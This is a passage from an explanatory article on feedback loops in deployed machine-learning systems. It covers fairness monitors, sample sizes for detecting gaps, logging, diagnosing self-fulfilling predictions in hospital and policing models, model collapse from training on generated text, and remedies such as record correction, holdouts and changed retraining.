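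In the second, an inspector divides a few visits among several locations. Each visit makes incidents at that location less frequent, while they become more frequent at locations the inspector doesn't visit. The monitor estimates how much the inspector's probability of discovering an incident differs between two locations.

The researchers tested both monitors on traces from ML-fairness-gym, Google's simulator. They varied the starting gap and the lending policy in the first case, and the number of locations, the speed of change and the allocation rule in the second. The estimates followed the true values closely, and an update took 3 microseconds for lending and 28 for inspections. The width of the lending interval follows from the paper's formula. For scores between 0 and c, the error for one group after t observations is at most

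c × √(2 ln(2/δ)/t)

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 10,000 applicants from each group and 95% confidence overall, the gap in mean scores is accurate to within about 6% of the scale, or 0.6 points if scores run from 0 to 10.

These tests confirm the calculation but not the rule of change, because the simulator followed the same rule that the researchers had given the monitor. The lending rule leaves out the credit checks that follow a rejection. If these checks steadily lowered a group's mean score by 10 points in total, the monitor would overstate the current mean by 5 points, because averaging over the whole history captures only half of a steady change that the rule omits. Its interval would keep narrowing around the wrong value. The guarantee is also only pointwise, and the method assumes that the team learns immediately whether a borrower repaid.

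### Two years of silence in court records

In a test on real records, the main difficulty was that outcomes arrived late. COMPAS is a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to commit another crime within two years. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) replayed in date order the records of defendants screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Their monitor compared how often COMPAS had rated Black and white defendants as high-risk, separately for those who reoffended and those who didn't. It raised an alarm if the rates differed by more than 10 percentage points.

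For the first two years the monitor could not produce a result, because nobody can count a high-risk rating as false until the defendant has gone two years without reoffending. Once the first outcomes were complete, the monitor detected the unfairness in less than a month. The researchers consider the two-year delay minor because courts use such tools for a long time. But every screening in the dataset had already taken place by the time the monitor raised an alarm. If ratings also affected later arrests, the feedback loop would have run for two years before the monitor could detect anything. The test can't show how well the monitor would work in that case, because the test treats the defendants as independent of each other.

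A team can get an earlier warning by also monitoring the share of each group rated high-risk, which is available from the first day. A gap between groups doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong, but a growing gap is a reason to investigate.

### How many observations a five-point gap needs

Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by 5 percentage points and do not change. To show that the gap isn't zero, the monitor has to know each rate to within 2.5 points. For 95% confidence overall, each group gets half of the permitted 5% error, so δ = 0.025. The constant-bias formula of Cano and colleagues then gives, for each group,

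n = ln(2/δ)/(2 × 0.025²) = 4.38/0.00125 ≈ 3,500

Their formula for a uniformly sound monitor gives about 16,600. The usual textbook approximation gives about 770 if the rates are near 50%, but it is less cautious and valid for one planned check.

| Guarantee | Applicants per group | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook approximation, one check | 770 | 4 months |
| Right at each moment | 3,500 | 1.5 years |
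| Right at all moments | 16,600 | 7 years |

As in the OPAB test, 3,500 applicants give only about an even chance of detecting the gap, and an 80% chance takes about 5,000. If the requirement permits a gap of 5 points and the real gap is 8, the monitor has to detect the 3-point excess, which takes about 9,700 applicants per group.

The last row is discouraging for slow loops, because a gap is unlikely to stay the same for seven years. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that also permits constant checking but can need far fewer cases. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that the system favours one group. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, the gambler's money is multiplied by

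1 + λ(Ŷₐ − Ŷ_b)

where Ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the result. If the approval rates are equal, no stake makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every pair and raise an alarm at 20 dollars. With rates of 52.5% and 47.5% and the ideal stake of about 0.1, the gambler typically gets there after about 1,200 pairs, or six months at 200 a month. A gambler who has to learn the right stake takes longer.

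The test is slow to detect a loop that starts late. If the rates are equal for the first 2,000 pairs, a fixed stake of 0.1 reduces the gambler's dollar to less than a cent, and the gambler then needs about 3,200 pairs to reach 20 dollars once the gap appears. Chugg and colleagues limit such losses by adjusting the stake as data arrive. A team could also start a new test each year. Five tests that each stop at 100 dollars, for example, would keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Chugg and colleagues also extend the test to allow a gap too small to matter.

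### What to log

None of this is possible unless the record contains the right entries, and teams can rarely reconstruct them later.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Date, case number and the inputs the model received | Recalculating a prediction or comparing similar cases |
| Model version and the dates of its training data | Separating jumps at retraining from gradual change |
| The prediction before and after any noise or correction | Measuring the prediction's effect |
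| The decision and who made it | Finding cases in which staff overruled the model |
| The person's group and how the team learned it | Comparing groups, and judging errors in the group data |
| The outcome, its date and how it arose | Separating, for example, patrol discoveries from residents' reports |
| The reason for any missing outcome | Telling a rejected applicant from one whose loan is still running |

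Adding each outcome as a new dated entry is better than overwriting the old one. The COMPAS monitor worked this way, with one entry for the screening, another for any new offence, and a shared number linking them. The log should also include regular counts of the people who could have used the system, since those who stop applying leave no entries.

In medicine, the log also has to include treatment. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* examines a readmission model whose warnings change patients' treatment. In its simulations, the choice of data source and of what to monitor made a large difference. The paper recommends telling users how well the chosen monitor is likely to perform.

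The baseline should be a fixed set of records from before release or, failing that, from the first few months after it, and the team should not replace it after retraining. Keeping the first released model also helps. If it produces the same wider gap on today's applicants, the applicants or their data have changed, so the new model alone can't explain the gap.

### An alarm for slow trends

Suppose a lender has 600 applicants per group per quarter and approves about 50% of each group, and the gap between the groups' approval rates grows by half a point each quarter. Chance typically moves the quarterly gap by about 2.9 points. Comparing the twelfth quarter with the first is a weak test, because the gap has grown by 5.5 points and the comparison's typical error is 4.1 points. Fitting a straight line through all twelve quarters works better, because the slope's typical error is 0.24 points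 per quarter, about half of the real growth. Doubling the length of the record cuts this error to roughly a third, a larger reduction than it gives for an average.

The team also has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among its checks. With a 5% limit over four years of quarterly checks, each check is allowed about 0.3%, so the slope has to reach about three times its typical error to set off an alarm. The loop in this example would typically do that in the sixteenth quarter, when the gap has grown by 7.5 points. With ten times as many applicants, it would do so in the eighth quarter, when the gap has grown by 3.5 points.

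Some uniformly sound monitors divide the allowed error among an unlimited number of checks. One formula by Henzinger and colleagues would give 3% to the first check, 0.8% to the second and 0.3% to the third, with ever smaller shares after that. This uses up most of the allowance before a slow loop has time to act, so dividing it evenly over a planned period is better here. The team also needs a separate limit on the gap, as it does with the measures of average and maximum increase.

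False alarms are most common at the start, when a few cases can produce a large gap. Baumeister and colleagues reduced them by starting each group's count with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them rated high-risk. This also makes real gaps look smaller. After 100 real cases per group, a true gap of 20 points appears as only 10. They suggest choosing such settings by running fair and unfair decision rules on simulated data and counting the alarms each sets off.

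How long a team needs to monitor depends on the slowest part of the process. If borrowers take two years to repay and 3,500 cases per group take a year and a half to arrive, the team can first compare repayment between groups reliably after three and a half years. A team that plans to monitor for one year can't check a requirement based on that comparison.

### Missing outcomes, missing groups and outdated rules

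More data can't fill every gap in the record. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 repay, the share of all applicants who would have repaid is between 57% and 97%, depending on how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. With a million applicants and the same proportions, the range would be just as wide. Researchers need monitors that report this uncertainty separately from random variation. The monitors also need to use partial information, such as a borrower's first six payments, without assuming that early outcomes always match later ones.

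Group data are often missing too, because organisations don't collect them or the law restricts their use. Guessing people's groups is a poor substitute. If two groups are the same size and 20% of the guesses are wrong in each, a real gap of 5 points appears as 3, and detecting it takes almost three times as many cases. If the guesses become less accurate over time, a growing gap could look stable. The monitor's interval would need to account for errors in the guesses, which requires regularly sampling people whose group the team knows.

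The rule of change may be the most important thing to monitor. Henzinger and colleagues list unknown changes and incomplete or noisy observations as open problems for their 2023 method. A simulator used before release depends on similar rules, such as how many points a default takes off a credit score. Each year, a lender could look up the current scores of a few hundred past applicants, including rejected ones, and compare them with the rule's predictions. The betting test could be adapted for this, with the gambler betting against the simulator instead of against equal approval rates. If the test raised an alarm, the team would know to correct the rule and rerun the simulation, possibly years before the harm was large enough to measure. Researchers could try this first on old records, checking whether such alarms would have come before the simulator's forecasts went wrong.

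## Finding which link causes the feedback

When a monitor raises an alarm or a patient complains, the team learns that an outcome has changed but not why. It can look for the cause in four steps: rule out outside drift, list the links through which decisions could return to the system, probe each link, and estimate how much each one contributes. The early steps need only records, but a probe can change how an organisation treats people, so it makes sense to shorten the list before probing.

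### A hospital model that seems to decay every year

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge, and gives extra follow-up care to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Each year the hospital discharges a group of 1,000 similar patients whose risk is 30% without this care and 15% with it. It retrains the model every year on the previous year's records, which show who returned but not who received the care.

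| Year | Predicted risk | Extra care | Patients who return | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 150 (15%) | Predictions twice too high |
| 2 | 15% | No | 300 (30%) | Predictions half of what they should be |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 150 (15%) | Predictions twice too high |

Each new model fits last year's records perfectly and is wrong by a factor of two this year. Retraining is the step that stops the care, so if the hospital retrained every six months, these patients would lose and regain their care twice as often. Engineers may retrain more often anyway, because the errors look like model decay on a dashboard and retraining is the usual response to decay.

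If the hospital never retrained, the predictions would stay twice as high as they should be, but the patients would keep their care. Over six years, 900 of them would return, compared with 1,350 under yearly retraining.

Training on all past records only slows the swing. If the hospital also keeps one year of records from before release, the predicted risk falls to 22.5% after one year of care and to 20% after two. Care then stops in every third year, and 1,200 patients return over six years. The errors are smaller and less regular, so the pattern is harder to recognise.

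Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Once a score is in use, it affects outcomes through the interventions it triggers, a causal path that did not exist when its developers fitted it. If they fit a new score to those outcomes and replace the old one with it, the new score is miscalibrated because the interventions change too. Liley, Emerson and colleagues call this way of replacing a score "naive updating" and also analyse what happens when a team does it repeatedly. Their argument is mathematical, so it doesn't show how many hospitals make this mistake.

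### Ruling out outside causes

The hospital can start with the timing of its errors. An ageing population might raise the risk steadily and a new record system might shift it once, but neither effect is likely to reverse direction after every retraining. Staff schedules or billing data may show how many patients received extra care each year, even if the model's training data don't. If similar patients at a nearby hospital without the model still return 30% of the time, an outside cause becomes less likely.

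Accuracy can vary a lot without any feedback. Adam and colleagues trained a model on intensive-care records from 1996 and 1997, never updated it, and tested it on each later year up to 2019. No patient's care depended on its predictions, yet its accuracy rose and fell noticeably. It tended to be lower in years with more women relative to men (a correlation of −0.61) and in years with a larger share of patients in their forties (−0.65). These correlations don't prove that the mix of patients caused the variation, but a team should check for changes in that mix before it suspects a loop.

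### What a change in accuracy can mean

A fall in accuracy can be a sign that a model is helping. One common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who returns above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. If the hospital example also includes 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, the AUC before release is 0.66. When the extra care halves the higher-risk patients' risk, 150 fewer patients return, but the AUC drops to 0.56. If the care instead raised their risk to 45%, the AUC would rise to 0.72.

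How the hospital treated patients before it used the model therefore affects what a change on the dashboard means. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out the possible combinations for a simple case, in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If nobody received the treatment before and the hospital now gives it to high-risk patients, a fall in AUC means benefit and a rise means harm. If everyone received it before and the hospital now withholds it from patients with a poor outlook, a rise in AUC means harm.

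In one example, a hospital uses a model that predicts survival to reserve radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited. Those patients die sooner, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if predicted risks match actual rates both before and after release, the model has not changed any treatment decision that affected outcomes. So a hospital that requires perfect calibration after release is requiring a model that has no effect. They recommend their table only for judging past deployments that nobody tested properly. For new models, they prefer trials in which randomly chosen caregivers see the predictions.

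*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) suggests measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If accuracy falls and clinicians usually follow the recommendations, the model may be preventing the outcome it predicts. If they rarely follow them, feedback through treatment is unlikely to explain the drop.

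The article also describes a loop that measuring accuracy would not reveal. A model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Without ECMO these patients die, and the retrained model gives the next such patients a 0% chance. Even if ECMO improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records can't show it. The numbers are illustrative.

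### Probing one link at a time

The map the team drew before release is a good first list of links, but the team should update it by asking staff what they do with the predictions. Knowing the type of model can shorten the list. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, point out that treatment can prevent a predicted death but can't change whether a patient already had a disease when a diagnostic model made its prediction. A diagnostic model can still affect who gets a confirming test, as in the biopsy example.

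Each of the five loop types calls for a different probe:

| Loop type | Probe | Sign that the link is active |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Count the people who could have come, using a source outside the system | The people who come change, but the population doesn't |
| Individual | Measure the trait itself with a test that plays no part in decisions | The trait changes differently after different decisions |
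| Feature | Compare the recorded input with an independent measurement | The record changes, but the trait doesn't |
| Model | Freeze the model, or train a copy on data collected independently of decisions | The trend stops, or the copy predicts something else |
| Outcome | Freeze the decision rule, and trace how a sample of outcomes arose | Outcomes stop moving with the predictions |

Tracing is often the easiest probe. The hospital could review the charts of 50 patients who had a predicted risk of 30% and did not return. If most of them received extra care, the hospital would have a strong candidate for the link causing the feedback within a week. A police department could check how many entries in its records came from patrols and how many from residents.

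Freezing one part of the loop gives stronger evidence. If the hospital freezes the model, the predicted risk stays at 30%, patients keep getting extra care and the swing stops. If it keeps retraining the model but freezes the decision rule, so that the same kinds of patients get extra care whatever their score, the swing also stops and the predicted risk settles at 15%, which is then correct.

Both freezes work because a loop needs all of its links. A successful freeze shows that a link belongs to the loop, but not that it's the only cause or the best link to repair. In this example, freezing the decision rule is the better repair because it keeps both the care and the accurate predictions.

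A freeze has to last at least one full turn of the loop, which is two years for the hospital. Conditions outside the loop keep changing during that time, so the team needs a comparison group, such as randomly chosen wards where the system runs as before.

### How much each link contributes

Researchers often estimate a link's contribution by removing it and measuring how much of the harm disappears. In the restaurant simulation, removing retraining prevented 55% to 75% of the venue losses. The percentages for different links don't have to add up to 100%.

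Suppose the gap between a lender's approval rates for two groups grows by 6 percentage points in a year. The lender suspects both its retraining and the credit checks that lower rejected applicants' scores, so it switches each on and off in a simulator.

| Retraining | Credit checks lower scores | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 6 points |
| Off | On | 2 points |
| On | Off | 1 point |
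| Off | Off | 0 points |

Removing retraining prevents 4 of the 6 points of growth, and removing the effect of credit checks prevents 5. These shares, 67% and 83%, add up to 150% because both include the 3 points that appear only when retraining and credit checks operate together. Retraining alone causes 1 point, and credit checks alone cause 2.

A lender can't switch off credit checks in real life, and testing every combination of ten links, each on or off, would take 1,024 runs. A practical compromise is to freeze one or two links in the running system, check whether the simulator predicts the result correctly, and use the simulator for the other combinations. If the prediction is wrong, the simulator's estimates for those combinations are not very reliable either.

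### Simulated retraining on real hospital records

Two groups of researchers have used real patients' records to simulate feedback. Neither studied a hospital that had used and retrained such a model.

Adam and colleagues used 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that when a model wrongly predicts death, the doctors switch to palliative care and the patient dies. Of every 1,000 patients, about 100 would die anyway. A model with a false-alarm rate of 20% would wrongly predict death for 180 of the other 900. If doctors always followed it, the next records would contain about 280 deaths, 180 of them caused by the model.

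In the simulation, the false-alarm rate kept rising over repeated updates while the AUC barely changed. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but its cut-off moved towards healthier patients. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed the problem. Retraining on the latest year alone was among the worst ways to handle this feedback, although earlier research had found it the best way to adapt to outside drift when the hospital changed its record system.

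A model that the researchers updated every year did better than one they never updated when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. False alarms rose more slowly when doctors followed only 50% to 90% of the predictions. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and it makes the extreme assumption that every wrongly flagged patient dies.

They also propose a test for this kind of loop. If the loop makes wrong predictions of death come true, the model should correctly predict a larger share of recorded deaths after release than before. With 1,000 training cases, the test detected the simulated loop after 20 new patients at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and after 440 at a rate of 5%. The test wouldn't work for the follow-up example, because successful care there makes the predictions wrong.

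Vaid and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which warnings save lives. They used records of about 130,000 patients from two hospital systems, one in New York and one in Boston, and set each model to catch 90% of deaths. They assumed that staff prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After one retraining, the share of survivors whom the Boston model correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors.

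This was an unusually bad round. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, the share fell from 60% to 48%, a relative loss of 20%. The researchers also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect, so the losses don't come from prevented deaths alone. But they report that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect. In the final version, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the loss after one retraining ranged from 9% to 39%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

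These simulations make it plausible that routine retraining can damage a useful model within one or two rounds. How often this happens in practice depends on how many warnings clinicians act on and how many outcomes they prevent. Hospitals would have to record both to estimate this.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested a crime-forecasting algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, officers received patrol locations from either the algorithm or the department's crime analysts, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests under the two conditions and found no significant difference in their ethnic make-up. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which sold this kind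 of software.

Because the assignment was random, weather, holidays and changes in crime should affect both kinds of day alike. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the immediate effect of replacing the analysts' locations with the algorithm's. If the algorithm had sent officers to places where they arrested a very different mix of people, the comparison could have detected it.

The smallest difference the comparison could detect depends on the number of arrests. For example, with 500 arrests in each condition and a group that makes up about half of them, a study has only an even chance of detecting a difference of 6 percentage points. The comparison also uses the analysts as its standard. If past patrols had distorted the records used by the analysts and the algorithm, both could send officers to the same overpoliced streets, and the result would again be no difference.

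The design could hardly detect a slow loop, because arrests and crime reports from one day enter the records that both methods can use on later days. An A/B test with pooled data has the same problem. If a loop raised one group's share of arrests from 50% to 55% over a year, the share would rise on both kinds of day, and the difference between the two kinds of day would stay near zero.

The trial also provides little evidence about the drug-crime loop that Lum and Isaac simulated, so its results don't contradict theirs. The trial used forecasts of burglary and vehicle crime, which victims often report themselves, so the link from patrols to new records is probably weaker than for drug offences.

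Testing for a slow loop would require keeping divisions and their records separate for years, and three divisions would be too few for a precise answer. An easier test is to train one copy of the algorithm on all records and another only on residents' reports, then check whether their maps grow more different over time. Differences in how readily people report crime could bias this test, but they can't explain a growing gap between the maps if they stay constant.

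### Why a diagnosis can fail

The most common obstacle is unrecorded information. Suppose the hospital flags 1,000 patients with an average risk of 30%. Half of them look sicker to the doctors and have a 40% risk, and the other half have a 20% risk. The doctors give extra care only to the sicker half, which lowers that group's risk to 20%. In the records, 20% of patients now return whether or not they received extra care. An analyst who doesn't know how sick the patients looked would conclude that the extra care does nothing and blame outside drift for the fall from 30% to 20%.

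Even a perfect record of outcomes can fit two explanations. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) gives the example of a shop that orders more stock because its software predicts a shortage. Sales then stay flat, either because demand was steady all along or because the order prevented the shortage, and the sales figures are identical in both cases.

Several systems can also act on the same people. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warns of kidney injury, which can be fatal. Of the 1,074 deaths in the records, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When staff acted effectively on half of the correct warnings, 185 of these deaths no longer appeared in the records. A second model, trained on those records to predict death, correctly identified 54% of survivors, down from 63%. The team that built the second model could search its own system for a loop and find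 nothing wrong.

The interference is more direct when two models run at once, because treating a patient in response to one model's prediction can make the other's out of date. In another simulation, the number of outdated predictions rose from 259 to 12,803 when staff acted on 75% of warnings instead of 10%.

A probe can also miss the cause when systems overlap. If a sepsis warning and a kidney warning both send a nurse to the same patients, switching off either one changes little, because the other still sends the nurse. A team that tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the feedback.

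Other links cause trouble only in combination. Suppose doctors in the original hospital example give the extra care to only 60% of flagged patients. The group's average risk is then 21%, which is above the cut-off, so the retrained model keeps flagging them and no swing occurs. If a training course raises that share to 70%, the average risk falls to 19.5% and the swing begins. The swing depends on the course, the cut-off, the effectiveness of the care and the retraining together. The team might blame any one of them, and changing any one enough would stop the swing.

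### Research on finding causes

Biswas and colleagues named causal reasoning as a research problem in 2023. They proposed using a simulation to vary possible causes (retraining frequency, decision thresholds, policies and the strength of people's reactions) and find which ones drive the loop. FairSense has since done part of this, but only for factors that the team thought to include. To find missing links, Biswas and colleagues suggest asking domain experts and affected people.

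Xie and colleagues published a more specific agenda in November 2026. It starts with the record, which would contain mostly the same entries as a monitor's log, plus the rule that turned each forecast into an action. Different departments and programs often hold these pieces separately, and once the connections between them are lost, nobody can recover those connections from the outcomes alone. The first open problem is to define a standard for the record detailed enough for diagnosis and simple enough for organisations to adopt.

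The second problem is to estimate what would have happened under a different action. This is harder for a time series because an action's effects carry over into later periods. For example, today's order changes next week's stock and therefore next week's order. The last problem is to design evaluations that separate forecasting skill from the effects of acting on the forecast. Xie and colleagues expect these problems to become more important as AI agents store the results of their own actions in memory and reuse them as if they were independent observations. The paper describes the problems but reports no experiments.

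Neither agenda covers which link a team should probe first, though the order matters because probes are slow. If each freeze lasts two years, testing ten links one after another would take twenty years. Probing several links at once in different wards would be faster and could reveal joint effects, but patients and staff move between wards, so one probe could affect the results of another. Researchers could compare such plans on simulated hospitals with hidden variables and overlapping models, and count how many years each plan takes to identify the links that cause the feedback.

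## Weakening or breaking the loop

A team that has found the links of a loop can choose to correct the data, change how it retrains the model, change the decisions, override some of them as they happen, or switch the system off. The evidence for most of these remedies is limited. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 studies that had tested a remedy over several rounds of retraining or on live users. Most other tests use a fixed dataset, so they can't show whether a remedy still works after the loop has repeated a few times.

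### Correcting the records

A police district that gets nine visits out of ten will supply about nine records out of ten, even if both districts have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the incidents that officers discover. If the department sends 90% of patrols to area A, it discards each incident found there with a probability of 90%, and each one found in area B with a probability of 10%. For 1,000 visits, this gives on average:

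| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Chance that a visit finds an incident | 10% | 11% |
| Incidents found | 90 | 11 |
| Share kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records added | 9 | 9.9 |

However patrols are split, the new records for areas A and B have the ratio 10 to 11, like the crime rates. If p is the share of patrols in A, each visit adds on average p × 0.10 × (1 − p) records for A and (1 − p) × 0.11 × p for B, and p(1 − p) cancels from the ratio. Patrols therefore settle at 10/21 ≈ 48% in A and 11/21 ≈ 52% in B. Without the rule, they would all end up in B.

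The researchers also tried the rule on PredPol's algorithm, with crimes simulated from estimates of drug use in Oakland. Each day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the simulated department chose one of two districts to patrol, with probability proportional to its predicted crime. In 300 one-year runs without the rule, the share of patrols in the busier district fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct 57%. With the rule, it still fluctuated a lot, but around 57%. The rule only filters incoming records, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's code.

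However, it wastes data, since the department in the table discards 82 of 101 incidents. The department could instead keep them all and divide each count by the area's share of visits, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B. But each incident in B then counts as ten, so a few chance discoveries can change B's estimate a lot.

Keeping old records also slows the recovery. If the archive starts with 900 records from A and 100 from B, and the department keeps them all, A's share takes about 58,000 visits to fall to 60%, which is more than a year and a half at 100 visits a day.

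The rule corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If two areas have equal crime but officers in one log twice as many of the offences they see, that area will end up with 67% of patrols and the other with 33%. The rule also needs some visits to every area. If a commander always sends patrols to the area with the most records, the other area will produce no new records for the rule to use.

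### Collecting data the system did not steer

When the model's decisions leave a gap in the data, the team has to collect some cases that the model didn't choose. Ensign and colleagues note that if two areas have equal crime, an officer who picked an area at random each day would eventually learn this.

Random patrols can expose a large distortion within months but are nearly useless for detecting a small one. Suppose a police department makes 100 visits a day and assigns five of them at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between crime rates of 10% and 20%, it needs about 400 random visits, which take 80 days. For rates of 10% and 11%, it needs about 29,000 random visits, which take 16 years.

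A lender can explore by approving a few applicants it would normally reject. In the earlier example, it rejected 400 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 240 would have repaid. If it approves a random 5% of those 400, or 20 people, about 12 will repay and 8 will default. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender loses 8 × 4 − 12 = 20 units, compared with a profit of 450 on its ordinary loans. In return, it can narrow its estimate of the share of all applicants who would repay from 57–97% to roughly 73–89%. But about eight people will have a default on their record, so the lender should explore with small loans or milder terms.

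A holdout group can remedy the loop if the team trains on it. Suppose the hospital whose follow-up care stopped and started every other year withholds the model-triggered care from 50 random patients out of 1,000 and trains only on those 50. The model keeps predicting a risk of about 30%, and the other 950 keep their care. Withholding care from the 50 leads to seven or eight extra readmissions a year, compared with an average of 75 when care stopped and started.

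With so few patients, about once every 13 years chance pushes the estimate down to the 20% cut-off or lower, and everyone would then lose the care for a year. Withholding care from 100 patients reduces this to about once every 60 years, but doubles the harm. Pooling several years of held-out patients is a better way to steady the estimate, provided that outside drift is slow.

An audit avoids this harm if someone can find out whether the model was right without changing anyone's treatment. For example, an employer could ask recruiters to assess 200 randomly chosen applications that its software rejected. This mainly requires staff time. The audit fails if the recruiters make the same errors as the model, which is more likely if they can see its scores.

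### Training on generated text

Companies that build language models have a similar problem, because text from earlier models ends up in the training data of later ones. In the extreme case, each new model trains only on the previous one's output. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of human text, and each model writes a million words for the next. There is a 37% chance that the first model never writes the word, and then no later model can learn it. Common words survive, so the vocabulary gradually shrinks.

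Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. It became widely known in 2024 through a paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, and some press reports warned that generated text would damage future models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming results depend on an unrealistic assumption. The early studies deleted all data after each round and trained the next model only on the latest model's output. If human and generated text accumulate instead, the average error no longer grows without limit.

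Schaeffer and colleagues also counted eight definitions of collapse, which explains some of the disagreement. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while another cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose rare cases, at an unknown rate, but expect no catastrophic loss of average performance.

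Researchers still disagree about whether accumulating data prevents collapse or only delays it, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites papers on both sides. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, consider collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data, and recovery nearly impossible. These claims are partly about different outcomes, since a model that stops improving hasn't necessarily become worse.

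*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from each other. One of these models trains only on another model's output but doesn't collapse, because that other model learns only from stable sources. Where generated text comes from may therefore matter more than how much of it there is.

As Hardt's analysis showed, errors fade much more slowly if a company keeps all its old generated text. In that case, if only 10% of the text added each round is human, roughly 63% of the error can remain after 100 rounds. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the loss of rare words. That loss is a reason to keep the original human text. Together, these results suggest that a company should keep its human text, continue adding to it, and discard old generated text.

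To do this, it has to know which text is generated. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting generated text, points out that the earlier studies of collapse offer no way to decide whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading laboratories already have large collections from when the internet was still mostly human text, but these can't cover later events.

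Filtering generated text for unwanted content may not be enough either. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on that data acquired the preference. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, which is common when a company trains successive versions.

Evidence from full-scale training is still limited. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) makes this point about earlier work, and its own experiments cover only one round of training on generated text.

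### Changing how the team retrains

Retraining less often slows a loop that runs through training data. In the earlier example with a gain of 1.1, the one-minute gap between two videos would grow to only 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 minutes in two years with quarterly retraining, instead of 9.8. This gives a monitor more time to detect the problem. However, the gain per round may rise, because people have longer to react to each version. The model also adapts more slowly to outside drift. Retraining less often does not affect a loop that runs through the inputs of a frozen model.

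Regularisation, such as the penalty δ on large predictions in Hardt's model, lowers the gain itself. It can also repair a ranking. In the earlier example of two videos with different feedback coefficients, the worse one settled at 10 minutes and the better one at 6. With a penalty of δ = 1, Hardt's formula gives

worse video: 2/(1 + 1 − 0.8) ≈ 1.7 minutes

better video: 3/(1 + 1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes

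Any δ above 0.4 ranks the better video first. At δ = 1, however, the predictions are only half the actual watch time. The platform can still use them to rank videos, but it has to double them before forecasting advertising revenue. To know how large a penalty it needs, the platform also has to estimate how strongly each video responds.

A third option is to correct for the model's own influence. The hospital could record who received extra care and train the model to predict the risk without that care. If the hospital believes the extra care halves the risk, it converts last year's 15% into 15/0.5 = 30%, and the care continues. If it wrongly believes the extra care reduces the risk by only a quarter, it gets 15/0.75 = 20%, which is not above the cut-off, and the care stops.

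The team has to estimate the effect from a trial or a holdout group, because a hospital that treats every high-risk patient has no untreated ones for comparison. The team must also choose the right goal. If it uses its knowledge of the model's influence only to reduce prediction errors, it may push people towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

### Changing the decisions

Sometimes moving a cut-off is enough to break the loop. If the hospital gives extra care to everyone with a predicted risk above 14% instead of 20%, the retrained model predicts 15%, the patients keep their extra care, and the prediction is correct. The hospital also has to pay for extra care for other patients with predicted risks between 14% and 20%.

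Replacing the cut-off with a gradual rule would also stop the swing, but with a worse result. If the share of patients who receive care rises evenly from none at a predicted risk of 10% to all at 30%, the predictions settle at about 21% and only 57% of patients get care. About 214 patients return each year, compared with 150 if all of them got care. The effects of changing loan approval rates need the same checking, since equal approval rates can lower the credit scores of the group they are supposed to help.

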